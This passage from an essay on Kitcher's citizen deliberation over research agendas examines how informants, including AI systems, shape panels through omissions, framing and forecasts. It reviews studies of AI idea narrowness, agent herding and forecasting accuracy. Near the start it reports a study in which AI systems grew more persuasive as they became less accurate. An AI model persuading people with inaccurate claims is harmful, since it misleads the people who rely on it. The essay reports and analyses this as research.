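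In the Oregon panels, people wanted facts they could check. This preference offers less protection against an informant that can quickly produce convincing facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI systems trying to persuade them. The systems were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A panel with several days and access to other experts could check some of those claims, but a person alone with the system would probably check very few.

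AI can also assist deliberation without giving people information about the world. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question of British public policy, and the system drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. The members ranked and criticised the drafts, and the system produced a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

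This system helps with the middle stage of Kitcher's procedure, when deliberators with tutored preferences look for a list that everyone can accept. It works from what the participants provide, so it has less scope than a tutor to introduce a slant. It could still favour some opinions over others in its drafts, although Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements took account of minority criticisms. The result supports using AI to help people combine their views, but it doesn't show that people can safely rely on AI to tell them which options exist.

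### From public policy to research

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people choosing among lines of research. The NASA forums on Mars come closer to this than most, but the organisers gave every group the same three missions, so the results cannot show what effect a different list would have had. Results about climate policy, casinos and party politics may not apply to decisions about research budgets.

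Informants probably have more influence when the subject is research. Most people have some opinion about taxes or wind farms before an expert speaks, and many have loyalties that make them slow to change it. Few have an opinion about whether to study protein folding or soil fungi. People also have less experience to draw on when they judge research. A juror in Aberfeldy, one of the three Scottish towns, could look at an existing wind farm nearby, but jurors cannot look at a discovery that has not been made. When Irish citizens had only two weekends to consider a technical subject, all of their recommendations followed the experts' proposals.

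Forecasts may be an exception. Decisions about research depend on uncertain predictions even more than decisions about casinos do. Deliberators who heard scientists from rival fields dispute those predictions might well react as the Oregon panels did, by calling the question unsettled and looking for firmer evidence. That would weaken the influence of any single forecaster, but not the influence of whoever wrote the list.

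Researchers could test this by giving each of a number of panels the same budget to divide and assigning the panels at random to one of two briefings. Both briefings would be accurate, but one would leave out a promising line of research. The researchers could then count how many panels with the shorter briefing asked whether anything was missing, and compare how the two groups divided their budgets. If the panels that heard about the line gave it substantial support and the others never asked what was missing, the person who wrote the shorter briefing would have made that part of the decision.

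## What AI systems offer when asked for research directions and forecasts

If an AI system wrote a panel's briefing, the omissions would depend on the kinds of ideas such systems tend to produce. Panels could find random omissions by comparing briefings, because a line of research missing from one would probably appear in another, but they would have much more trouble finding an omission common to every system. Researchers have started to measure how closely AI-generated research ideas resemble one another and how well AI systems predict research results. Most of these studies concern single papers and experiments, which are much smaller than the lines of research Kitcher's deliberators would compare.

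### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas from AI agents in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. In each run, they gave an agent the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked it for a new idea. They tested five agent frameworks. The simplest made a single request to a language model, and the others took the model through steps such as searching the literature, criticising its own drafts or ranking rival hypotheses. All five included instructions to be original, and one set of instructions required an idea "unlike anything seen before".

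The ideas were original mostly in their methods. A language model compared each idea with its five starting papers and found a new method in 90.4 per cent of cases but a new research question in only 10.5 per cent. The true share of new questions may be even lower, since a question missing from those five papers could easily appear in another. For example, agents given five papers on machine learning with networks of linked data proposed systems called PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR and PolyDiff-GNN, which mostly recombine techniques from those papers. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

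Deliberators set the agenda mainly by choosing among questions, though they also need to hear about methods, because a better method can make research cheaper or more likely to succeed. An agent that took its questions from the existing literature on contraception would offer better ways of answering questions that earlier researchers had chosen. If those researchers had consulted only men, the agent's list would still reflect that choice, even though every idea on it was new in some respect.

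### How much narrower the ideas are

Tang and Yang also compared the ideas with human papers on four measures. All except frontier alignment use a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The distance between two such lists, **u** and **v**, each scaled to length one, is 1 − **u**·**v**. This is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

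Exploration breadth is the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same research area. The human figure is the average distance between the papers the agents started from. Exploration distance is how far an idea lies from the average of its five starting papers. The human figure uses later papers that cited at least one of those five. Frontier alignment is the share of a field's most common keywords in the following year that appear anywhere in the ideas. Potential impact is the average citation score, adjusted for research area and year, of the 20 human papers most similar to an idea.

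Four of the five language models were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was more capable but more expensive, so Tang and Yang ran it only 2,400 times, on starting papers from 2022. The table gives its results separately, with the human papers that match its sample.

| Measure | All AI ideas | Human papers | GPT-5.4 ideas | Matching human papers |
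|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Exploration distance | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Frontier alignment | 28.5% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Potential impact | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

The difference in breadth was only 7.5 per cent, but it appeared in 11 of the 12 fields. In the other, mathematics, AI ideas were very slightly broader than human papers. The difference in exploration distance was about a fifth and appeared in every field. Consulting several systems would help a little, because ideas from different language models were 0.570 apart on average, further than the overall AI figure but closer together than the human papers.

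The design of the comparison probably explains some of the gap. Thousands of people with different training, equipment and data wrote the published papers, whereas each agent began with five abstracts, and combining five papers tends to produce something close to their average. A later human paper may also cite one of the five only for a technique and be about a different subject. An agent with a more varied starting point might suggest a wider range of research. But an organiser who asked an agent to summarise a field and suggest what to do next would be using it much as Tang and Yang did.

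The frontier score is harder to interpret because it rewards agreement with human researchers. Kitcher complains that researchers neglect some needs, so a good adviser would sometimes recommend work that hardly anyone takes up the following year. A low score would be welcome if the agents had found neglected questions, but they mostly stayed close to their starting papers. The impact score is weak evidence because, when Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, they found a correlation of only about 0.16 between a paper's citations and those of its neighbours.

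GPT-5.4's ideas were in areas about as highly cited as those of the human papers, but they were closer together and closer to the starting papers than the average for all the models. This suggests that a better model can choose more promising areas without exploring more widely, though OpenAI has released several stronger models since. GPT-5.4's low frontier score is less informative, because the score of the matching human papers fell too, presumably because a smaller sample contains fewer keywords.

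A comparison with unpublished human ideas avoids some of these problems. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) used five datasets of product ideas and similar creative tasks. In one, 42 Dutch students produced 774 ideas for unusual uses of things, and GPT-3 produced 781. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five datasets, though the difference ranged from small to very large. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models, and product ideas differ from research programmes, but the result still makes it less likely that academic publishing explains the whole gap. A simpler explanation is that ideas from one model vary less than ideas from 42 different people.

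Other studies are more favourable to AI. In an experiment with more than 100 researchers, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that AI-generated ideas were rated higher than experts' ideas for novelty and slightly lower for feasibility. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports that the advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. AI-generated ideas could also be rated highly and still lack variety, because a reviewer who sees one idea cannot tell that many others resemble it.

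The strongest examples of originality come from mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) notes that the disproof used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. The result is much more than a minor variation on earlier work, but it still fits the pattern of a new method for an old question.

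### When agents choose the question

Fujimura gave agents more freedom. A human described the research area in one or two sentences. An agent then listed candidate questions, chose one, ran the study on a laptop using public data and wrote a paper. Fujimura reported every run, whereas researchers in some earlier demonstrations had picked the best results.

Small changes in the instructions seemed to have large effects. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agents proposed studies of subjects such as document retrieval and caches, which store data for quick reuse. In one run, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage or caching, which matched the kinds of limits the instructions had placed on the run. Fujimura then removed the field from the instructions and suggested looking for societal problems to study with open data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidates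 concerned such problems, and the agent chose a study of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water. The new instructions also told the agent not to take topics from its own working limits and described a different readership, so the suggestion may not account for the whole change.

Whoever writes such a sentence for a panel may have a lot of power over the agenda without knowing it. Nobody meant the storage limits to suggest a research topic. Fujimura sees an advantage in this, because the human choice of area becomes short, explicit and testable. An organiser could give the same agent ten descriptions of the area and compare the lists, which would be hard to do with a committee of scientists.

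After settling the instructions, Fujimura reported five complete runs using GPT-6.1 Sol, a more recent model than GPT-5.4. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions covering nine subjects, including disasters, water and cultural heritage, but the five questions they chose were much more alike. Four used the same kind of satellite data, and two relied on the same inventory of American wetlands, although the runs did not share their lists.

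The agents ruled out many candidates as infeasible, either because they could not get the data or because no public record existed against which to check the answer. In one run, the candidate with the second-highest score was a study of whether software for separating sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it could not access the necessary files. A research council could have asked for them, or paid someone to build a substitute. Deliberators who saw only the remaining candidates could therefore mistake what an agent could do in 12 hours on a laptop for what science could do.

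A different model, GPT-6 Astra, criticised the agent's top five candidate questions in each run. Its comments always changed how the agent carried out the chosen study, but never which study it chose. The agent's instructions forbade it to adopt or reject a candidate because of the critic's rankings or suggested new topics. The criticism could therefore improve a question on the list but was unlikely to add one. A human organiser who asks outside experts to comment on a finished briefing may create the same problem.

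These findings come from five runs of one model, and no experiment separated the effects of the individual instructions. The only reviewers were other AI systems, which gave the papers fairly low novelty scores. In 19 of 20 reviews, they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

### Agents that follow other agents

An agent that surveys a field must also decide which papers deserve attention, and may take other readers' choices into account. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, tested this with 1,000 agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, in ten groups of 100. Each agent saw the titles and abstracts of 114 articles from the *American Economic Review* and said which it would read in full. In five groups, the agents chose independently. In the other five, they chose one after another and could see how many earlier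 agents in their group had picked each article.

Agents who could see these counts picked 14.3 articles on average, while the others picked 17.3. Their five groups together picked 73 different articles, compared with 90 for the independent groups. In a typical group with counts, 80 per cent of the picks went to about 13 articles, compared with about 23 in an independent group. The overall rankings were almost identical, so the counts mainly shifted picks towards articles the agents already tended to favour.

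A random head start could also give an article a lasting advantage. In a second experiment, Chupilkin took 20 articles of middling popularity and gave a random half of them five picks before any agent had chosen. Later agents picked an article 60 per cent of the time when it had this head start and about 14 per cent when it did not. Every article had the head start in some groups and not in others, so differences in quality cannot explain the result.

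The agents followed popularity, as people do, but with less reason. People often do so sensibly, because earlier readers may know something they don't, but the agents were copies of one model reading the same abstracts, and the invented head starts contained no information. If agents compiled Kitcher's atlas of scientific significance and passed such counts to one another, an early accident could make one finding look much more important than another. Hiding the counts would remove that problem, but the copies still wouldn't be independent readers. Even without counts, 500 agents left 24 of the 114 articles unchosen.

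The experiment measured only what one model said it would read from one economics journal, and the agents had no reading time to save. It therefore does not show how popularity would affect an agent with a real research task, but it gives designers a good reason to check whether adding agents broadens a search or just repeats it.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Deliberators also need forecasts, and researchers have compared AI systems with human experts at making them. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions, each of which describes an experiment in physics, chemistry or biology and asks what happened. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen the results in training. Fifteen models answered between 14 and 26 per cent of the questions correctly, and human specialists about 20 per cent.

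The models did about 3 percentage points better on average when the questions came with background facts chosen by experts. When the models wrote the background themselves, their accuracy usually fell. An AI forecast may therefore depend partly on a human informant who chooses which facts the system receives.

The specialists were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. Specialists correctly answered about 5 per cent of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80 per cent of those they rated most feasible. The models got about 20 per cent right whatever rating they gave. A panel could rely on the few guesses a specialist rated highly and ignore the rest, but it could not use a model's ratings to decide which of the model's guesses to trust.

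Specialists could partly remedy this by choosing which forecasts to request, since the models did better on questions that the specialists considered predictable. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the confidence of later models may match their accuracy more closely. An earlier study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), found that models outperformed the experts and were more often right when their confidence was high. The two studies used different questions, so a model's confidence may be a good guide to its accuracy in one field but not in another.

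AI systems have done well at predicting the results of AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to predict which of two competing ideas would perform better and let it search for related papers. The system was right 64.4 per cent of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of 25 human experts, and 63.6 per cent of the time on unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated, so it was not just remembering results. It still chose the worse idea in more than a third of cases, compared with half for random guessing.

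In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested AI forecasts of 3,068 results from 39 papers and concluded that such forecasts could be useful for policy and research. Vivalt also concluded that if AI can already forecast results this well, economics studies that only slightly change what people expected may not be worth much.

People setting a research agenda most need help forecasting studies whose results are uncertain, since nobody needs to fund a study for its answer if everyone already knows it. But an AI system could score well on a forecasting test by getting the predictable results right. Its average accuracy would then be weak evidence of how well it makes the forecasts that matter most.

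### Predicting a whole line of research

Kitcher's experts have a harder job than predicting one result. They must estimate, for example, how likely ten years of work is to produce a usable malaria vaccine, and how much the work will cost. Sehwag and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Vivalt tested predictions of results, not costs. When Sehwag and colleagues asked about feasibility, they meant whether someone could predict a result without an experiment, not whether a project could succeed.

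Small errors in estimating each step of a long programme can produce a large error in the final forecast. Suppose a vaccine depends on six independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A forecaster who puts each step at 90 per cent will get 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, which is about twice the true chance. In the earlier example of a treatment and a puzzle in physics, a much smaller error changed the deliberators' decision.

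Real research programmes are less rigid than this. Researchers who fail at one step may find a way round it, and an unexpected result may lead them to a better goal. That flexibility improves their chances but makes a forecast harder to calculate, because much of it depends on decisions nobody has made yet. The forecast also depends on money, since a line of research that looks hopeless with one laboratory might look reasonable with twenty.

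Forecasters also have fewer outcomes to learn from for long research programmes than for single experiments. A benchmark can contain thousands of published experiments, but only a few programmes have run for decades with a clear goal and a known cost. Programmes that lost their funding halfway or never started leave no final result to score. A system that predicts experiments well could still help by estimating individual steps, as long as a panel didn't treat its score on experiments as evidence about the whole programme.

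### Forecasts that nobody tests

If an expert says that a line of research will fail, a funder may reject it. Nobody then does the work, so nobody discovers whether the expert was right, and the funder's records will never contain evidence against the forecast.

Suppose a funder can choose among 100 lines of research and backs the 40 that a forecaster rates highest. Twenty succeed, as the forecaster expected. The funder's records would be the same whether 5 or 30 of the other 60 would have succeeded.

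A funder who follows an overly optimistic forecast pays for the research and sees it fail, but an overly pessimistic forecast goes undetected because the funder never pays for the research that would disprove it. Engineers who retrained an AI system on the outcomes would therefore correct its excessive optimism but not its excessive pessimism. Jeannot worries that an error in published research could enter the training data of later systems and influence their hypotheses. An unjustified rejection could have a similar effect, because the neglected line of research would produce no papers for those systems to learn from.

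This weakens one of Kitcher's safeguards, the record of each expert's past performance. A cautious forecaster might approve 10 lines of research, of which 9 succeed, while a bolder one approves 40, of which 20 succeed. If deliberators look only at the success rate among approved lines, they will prefer the cautious forecaster, by 90 per cent to 50. But the bolder one found 11 more successes, which may have been well worth the 19 extra failures.

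If an AI system forecasts that a drug won't work and nobody tests it as a result, the forecast can be false without anyone finding out. This differs from the self-fulfilling predictions that concerned Bengio and colleagues, which become true because they were made. A system that ignored its own influence when forecasting could avoid self-fulfilling predictions and still make errors that nobody discovered.

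Researchers are already designing AI systems to decide which ideas deserve a test. Sehwag and colleagues describe a workflow in which a model predicts the results of many possible experiments, and researchers review the most promising ones and either run them or archive them for later. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that current models are not accurate enough for this, but present the workflow as a way for better models to speed up discovery. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models on 11,488 pairs of competing ideas to predict which idea in a pair will do better before anyone runs an experiment.

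Agents that can produce hundreds of thousands of ideas need some filter, and archiving an idea is better than deleting it. But someone needs a reason to open the archive. If the only reason would be a new forecast from the same system that filtered the idea out, the idea will probably stay there.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) considers a different kind of forecast, one that tries to predict which ideas a research community will later pursue. It suggests that such forecasts could help people decide which problems and methods to prioritise. They might show where a field is heading, but they are a poor guide to what researchers should study. If funders favoured the predicted topics, researchers would have more reason to work on them, and the forecasting system would look more accurate than it was.

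Human committees also rarely learn what would have happened to the proposals they turned down. The usual protection is that a rejected researcher can apply somewhere else. Suppose each of ten funders has a 70 per cent chance of rejecting a good line of research. If they judge it independently, the chance that all ten reject it is about 3 per cent. That rises to 70 per cent if they all follow one AI system that is just as likely to be wrong.

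The problem is also smaller where testing a forecast takes little time or money. A programmer who disagrees with a forecast about new software can often test the forecast in an afternoon. A forecast about a vaccine or a particle accelerator may go untested for decades unless a funder backs some research it expects to fail, perhaps by choosing a few projects at random.

### Who sets the priorities now

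AI companies use agents extensively in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. It also states that "people still set our research priorities" and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

The published figures give this some support. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which separates high-level planning, or deciding what to work on, from designing ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. Humans also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

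But the amount of text an agent produces is a poor measure of its effect on a decision. OpenAI counted tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. A list of ten possible projects might take 500 tokens, and the code for one of them might take a million. Such lists would barely affect OpenAI's figures, even if researchers chose all their projects from them.

The scheme also counts research ideas as design, separately from deciding. This is reasonable, but it means people could make every decision while agents drafted most of the options. A researcher who picked the best of ten AI-generated ideas could truthfully say that a person had set the priority, but would still be in the position of the deliberators who chose between projects A and B because nobody had mentioned C. OpenAI does not report how often its researchers pursue ideas suggested by agents or add their own.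 Those figures would be better evidence of agenda power than the token counts are.

OpenAI's researchers are better protected than a citizens' panel would be, because they know the field well enough to reject a poor list of research directions and write their own. They may do so less often as agents produce more material for them to check, though the opposite could happen if agents took over enough routine work to give them more time to think.

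OpenAI also says that the public needs to understand how AI research is progressing to have a meaningful voice in it. When the company provides that information, it is reporting on its own work and has an obvious interest in how people judge it. It acknowledges that its measurements are preliminary and wants a law requiring AI companies to track their progress publicly. Such a law would help citizens check the company's account if regulators, rather than the companies, decided what to measure.

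Governments have also begun to build AI into their research programmes. In late 2025, the United States Department of Energy announced the Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. It connects supercomputers and AI systems across 17 national laboratories, and its planners want agents to propose hypotheses, design experiments and suggest next steps. People chose the broad research areas, which include energy, materials, biotechnology and nuclear security, but if the plan works, agents will draft many of the options within them.

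Jeannot argues that the mission reflects the priorities of politicians and industrial partners more than those of scientists. He points out that climate science is not among its areas and attributes this to the administration's hostility to climate research. He expects questions outside the programme to become harder to pursue, because research without the same AI support will be slower, less visible and less attractive to funders. His essay does not measure any of these effects. Scientists outside the mission can still study the climate with other funding, and an elected government is entitled to some say over what public laboratories do.

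Still, the effect could outlast the government that caused it, as in Kitcher's story of the contraceptive pill. If ten years of AI support made materials research faster and cheaper but left climate research unchanged, a later government that cared equally about both could follow an honest forecast and continue to favour materials.

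## Whether the informant's power can be checked

Anyone who briefs a panel has some influence on what it decides. Lawyers influence juries too, but a trial can still be fair because each lawyer can answer the other and the jury knows what both of them want. A defender of Kitcher's procedure could therefore accept most of what his critics say and argue that informants' power is acceptable as long as there are several informants and other people can challenge what they say and what they leave out. This argument requires less of scientists than Kitcher does, because it needs only tutors with different interests rather than the disinterested tutors whom Eigi thought Kitcher could not explain.

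### What counts as a challenge

The philosopher Helen Longino has set out what such a challenge requires. Scientists interpret evidence using background assumptions, which can carry personal preferences into their theories. Longino's remedy is criticism from scientists with other points of view, but she insists that it must check both sides, because a discussion that simply spreads one person's outlook to everyone else doesn't correct anything.

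She gives four conditions. A community needs recognised public places for criticism, such as scientific journals and conferences. Its members must respond to criticism by changing their views or explaining why they won't. They need public standards that critics and defenders can both appeal to. And they must treat one another as intellectual equals, with some allowance for differences in ability and training.

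A panel can easily invite criticism without responding to it. The Dutch climate website collected complaints that its list of options was too short, but the list stayed the same.

Longino's conditions are harder to apply to a research agenda than to a theory. She wants a community's goals to be open to criticism, but she requires the community to answer only criticism that bears on those goals. A tutor surveying research on crop yields could use this rule to dismiss a question about who will own the seed. Deliberators cannot accept that dismissal, because they have met to decide what the goals should be.

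Most citizens will never take part in such criticism. Moore (2017), in *Critical Elitism*, accepts that experts and lay people are unequal, and thinks citizens may reasonably leave a question to experts if they have actually judged that they should. But in his view, experts keep their authority only by continuing to justify themselves to people who could still protest or reject their advice.

One of his cases concerns the IPCC's 2007 report, which predicted that Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035 instead of 2350. It also stated that 55 per cent of the Netherlands is below sea level, when that share is actually at risk of flooding. The Dutch agency responsible for the second mistake set up a website where anyone could report further errors, and a blog where its scientists debated climate sceptics. Moore thinks that inviting criticism strengthens an institution's authority. It works well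 against false statements, but readers who check every sentence of a briefing will not discover an option that the briefing leaves out.

Kuyper (2018), in an admiring *Book Review*, questions whether Moore should hold all experts to much the same standard when some write binding rules and others only campaign. By that reasoning, whoever compiles a research panel's list should have to justify more than a witness who argues for one item on it. Kuyper makes two other points that apply to panels: a considered decision to trust an expert looks the same from outside as blind faith, and minorities who keep losing may not accept decisions just because experts have explained them.

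A general permission to object therefore does little by itself. Deliberators need particular arrangements that make steering harder, or at least easier to notice.

### Rival informants

In an earlier example, an adviser wanted projects funded whatever their merits. Only 30 out of 100 were promising, but the adviser used a flattering study to persuade the deliberators to fund 60. Suppose a rival who wants the money kept for another field can also commission studies. The rival could look at the 60 projects that passed and certify just one of the promising ones. Only 29 of the other 59 (49 per cent) would be promising, so the deliberators would fund the certified project and reject the rest.

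The adviser could answer by exposing one dud, which would leave 29 promising projects out of 58 and bring the deliberators back to exactly 50 per cent. The rival could then certify another promising project. Each can keep undoing the other's advantage by revealing a little more, until the deliberators know which 30 projects are promising.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) prove a general version of this in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. In their model, the advisers choose their studies at the same time and can commission any study they like. If two advisers have exactly opposed interests and their payoffs meet a further condition, as they do in this example, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

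The freedom to study anything matters a great deal. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) imagine two companies, each with a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either reveal whom its own drug will help or reveal nothing.

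If both drug companies stay silent, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one reveals its information, its share falls to 20 per cent and its rival's rises to 40, because every patient who was going to buy anyway and gets bad news goes to the rival. If both reveal their information, each sells to 34 per cent. They would agree to reveal it if they could collude, but in competition each does better by staying silent. The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug.

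Gentzkow and Kamenica show that this holds much more widely. Competition is guaranteed to leave people no less informed than collusion would, whatever the advisers want, only if each adviser alone could add any information that all of them could supply together. Scientists competing for a research budget rarely meet this condition. A cosmologist cannot run an oceanographer's pilot study, so an organiser who invites both should also give each access to the other's data, or pay a third laboratory to test both proposals.

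The model also rests on the assumption that deliberators can absorb everything they hear without effort, so nobody can bury a rival's evidence under other material. That assumption is doubtful for a panel with two weekends, and more doubtful if one of the informants is an AI system that can produce fifty pages of claims in a few minutes. The order of speaking also matters, because advisers who take turns may withhold something useful to avoid provoking an unwelcome reply. In an experiment also called *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compare a single sender with two who reveal information in turn.

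Competition exposes omissions less reliably. In the example of projects A, B and C, A wins if nobody mentions C. A's advocate would lose the money by mentioning C, and B's advocate would gain nothing, so Kitcher's record of their disagreement would not include C. Rivals expose an omission only if one of them wants the missing project funded, or at least wants the favourite to lose.

A panel could consult several AI systems, but ideas from different models overlap more than human papers do, so the systems may well leave out the same projects even without sharing a goal. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, warn that the range of questions will narrow if every researcher asks the same system what to study. They accept that better systems might compensate, for example by deliberately varying their assumptions. Meanwhile, they want funders to keep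 their portfolios broad and favour open or publicly governed models, so that a few companies' design choices don't determine which questions are easy to pursue.

### Adding options and calling witnesses

Deliberators who suspect an omission could look for the missing project themselves. The Netherlands' citizens' assembly on climate, which met between January and September 2025, gave its members much more control than the earlier Dutch website did. They decided, as far as possible, what information they wanted and which experts and stakeholders to invite.

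Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, in *The Experts the People Want*, used this assembly for a survey experiment on the wider public. They told a randomly selected half of their respondents that the members had chosen the information and the experts. The other half read only that experts had informed the members. The comparison tests whether people trust expert information more when they know that citizens chose its source.

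Trust is worth measuring because a government can more easily ignore an assembly that nobody believes. But the public's trust in a panel may not reflect the quality of the witnesses it invited. To find out whether the right to call witnesses reduces steering, researchers would have to give it to some panels and not to others, then see whether the panels with the right discovered options the organisers had left out.

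The right also takes time away from everything else. A panel with 40 hours can spend four hours on each of ten options, or 24 minutes on each of a hundred. For *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, Pfeffer interviewed 14 people who had organised, commissioned, advised or studied such assemblies. Those who wanted assemblies to help governments act preferred narrow agendas, while those who wanted to challenge governments preferred open ones.

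Both preferences have some support from real assemblies. Members of the French assembly, who had a lot of freedom to develop their own ideas, proposed a constitutional change to make ecocide a crime, which a government would have been unlikely to put on its own list. The British assembly covered so many subjects that its organisers divided the members into small groups, and officials then doubted that the groups' recommendations represented the whole assembly. Long lists of recommendations also make it easier for a government to adopt only the ones it already liked. Finland's assembly avoided these problems by appraising 14 proposals, but the government had written all of them.

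A German assembly on food suggests a compromise. Its organisers limited members to nine recommendations so that they had to set priorities, but did not limit the subjects in the same way. A research panel could likewise hold an early session to add projects to the list, then decide for itself which to cut. Its members are unlikely to add research that only a few specialists know about, so the panel might also pay someone from a neighbouring field to read the list and say what is missing.

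### Publishing what the informant left out

Searching is easier if deliberators can see what the informant considered and rejected. Organisers seldom provide such a record even for their choice of witnesses. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) examined the public reports of 23 British citizens' assemblies, panels and juries on climate change. Every report gave some information about how representative the citizens were, but none described in detail how the organisers had found and selected the experts, or the people who oversaw them.

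Readers have no way to tell whether the organisers chose well. Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023) note in *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics* that mini-publics vary in how they select and present evidence, and that people often worry that sponsors and organisers will use it to manipulate the result. Roberts and colleagues recommend that organisers publish the selection process for every role.

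An informant could do the same for options by publishing the rule for including a project, the projects that failed it and the reason each one failed. If project C were listed as rejected for "too few published results", deliberators could ask whether that was a good reason to drop a project with a 40 per cent chance of success.

Scientists have sometimes openly excluded a whole subject. In 1775, after decades of examining claims that came to nothing, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer consider reports of perpetual motion machines. Critics called the decision tyrannical, and they could object because the Academy had stated what it was excluding. Inventors also knew that only a machine that plainly worked would reopen the question. If the Academy had quietly discarded the reports, it would have saved as much time without facing any criticism.

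AI systems make this kind of record easy to keep, because software can save every candidate and every instruction. Fujimura's agents wrote down the questions they rejected, including the study of bird calls. Heidari used Anthropic's Claude to search the literature for her paper with Mohseni, and published a log of every query and the list of works it found.

Publishing the rejected projects and the reasons for rejecting them has limits. Few deliberators will read a list of 5,000 projects, and an informant could fill it with absurd ones to make the chosen few look sensible. The stated reason for a rejection may not be the real one, particularly when an AI system writes the explanation afterwards. The list will also omit any project the informant never thought of. Most of the value of publication probably comes from specialists and campaigners outside the panel, who will look for one project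 they care about and complain if it is missing.

### Dividing the informant's job

Kitcher already has the experts make forecasts and the arbitrator draft agendas. An organiser could complete the separation by asking a third party to compile the list, so that nobody did more than one of these jobs.

Dividing the work between a compiler and a forecaster works against steering that takes more than one step. The informant who favoured project B had to leave out C and also report A's chance of success as 15 per cent. A compiler acting alone who dropped C would hand the money to A, and a forecaster acting alone who understated A's chance would hand it to C, so they could help B only by acting together. But an informant who favoured A needed just one step, either dropping C or raising A's chance to 25 per cent, and dividing the work would prevent neither.

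An organiser could check the drafting by asking two people to prepare agendas separately from the same weights and forecasts. If arithmetic alone determines the agenda, the two versions should match. Any difference would show deliberators where a drafter had used judgement.

The separation may be only formal. A compiler and a forecaster from the same small field may have trained together and may compete for the same grants. An organiser who gave all three jobs to one AI system under different instructions would get three reports that could share the same blind spots. Real independence is also inefficient, because the person who knows a project well enough to describe it is often best able to estimate its chances of success.

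### Changing the wording and the order

Framing is easier to measure than omission, because researchers can vary it deliberately. An organiser could adapt Tversky and Kahneman's experiment to a research briefing. One group would hear the genome project described as a route to cures, and another would hear it described as a way to study how organisms develop. The difference in support between the groups would show how much the result depended on the description.

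Small panels are too noisy for this test. With 50 people in each group and support near 50 per cent, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 20 points. The earlier Dutch exercise was large enough that its organisers could have detected a swing of about 2 points by splitting the participants in half. A research council with a panel of 100 could run the test beforehand in a survey of a few thousand people, then rewrite whichever descriptions produced the largest swings.

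A swing does not show which description is better. Both may be accurate, and some of the swing may come from information that only one of them contains. The organiser could give every deliberator both descriptions.

The order of the options and the order of the votes need a similar test. If Anna, Ben and Clara's chair ran the votes in all three orders, which would take a few minutes, the three would see from the different winners that they have a majority cycle. They would then have to choose an option by more discussion or by a rule that doesn't depend on the order.

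None of these tests reveals a missing project if every group has the same list. An organiser would also have to give some groups an extra option and see how much support it took from the others. That shows how much leaving out that option matters, but it works only for options the organiser has already thought of.

### Scoring the forecasts

If a forecaster says that a line of research has a 20 per cent chance of success and it succeeds, was the forecast wrong? One case cannot settle this, but a long record can. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. It is

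(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the line succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 0.2 for a line that succeeds scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The same forecast for a line that fails scores only 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many lines.

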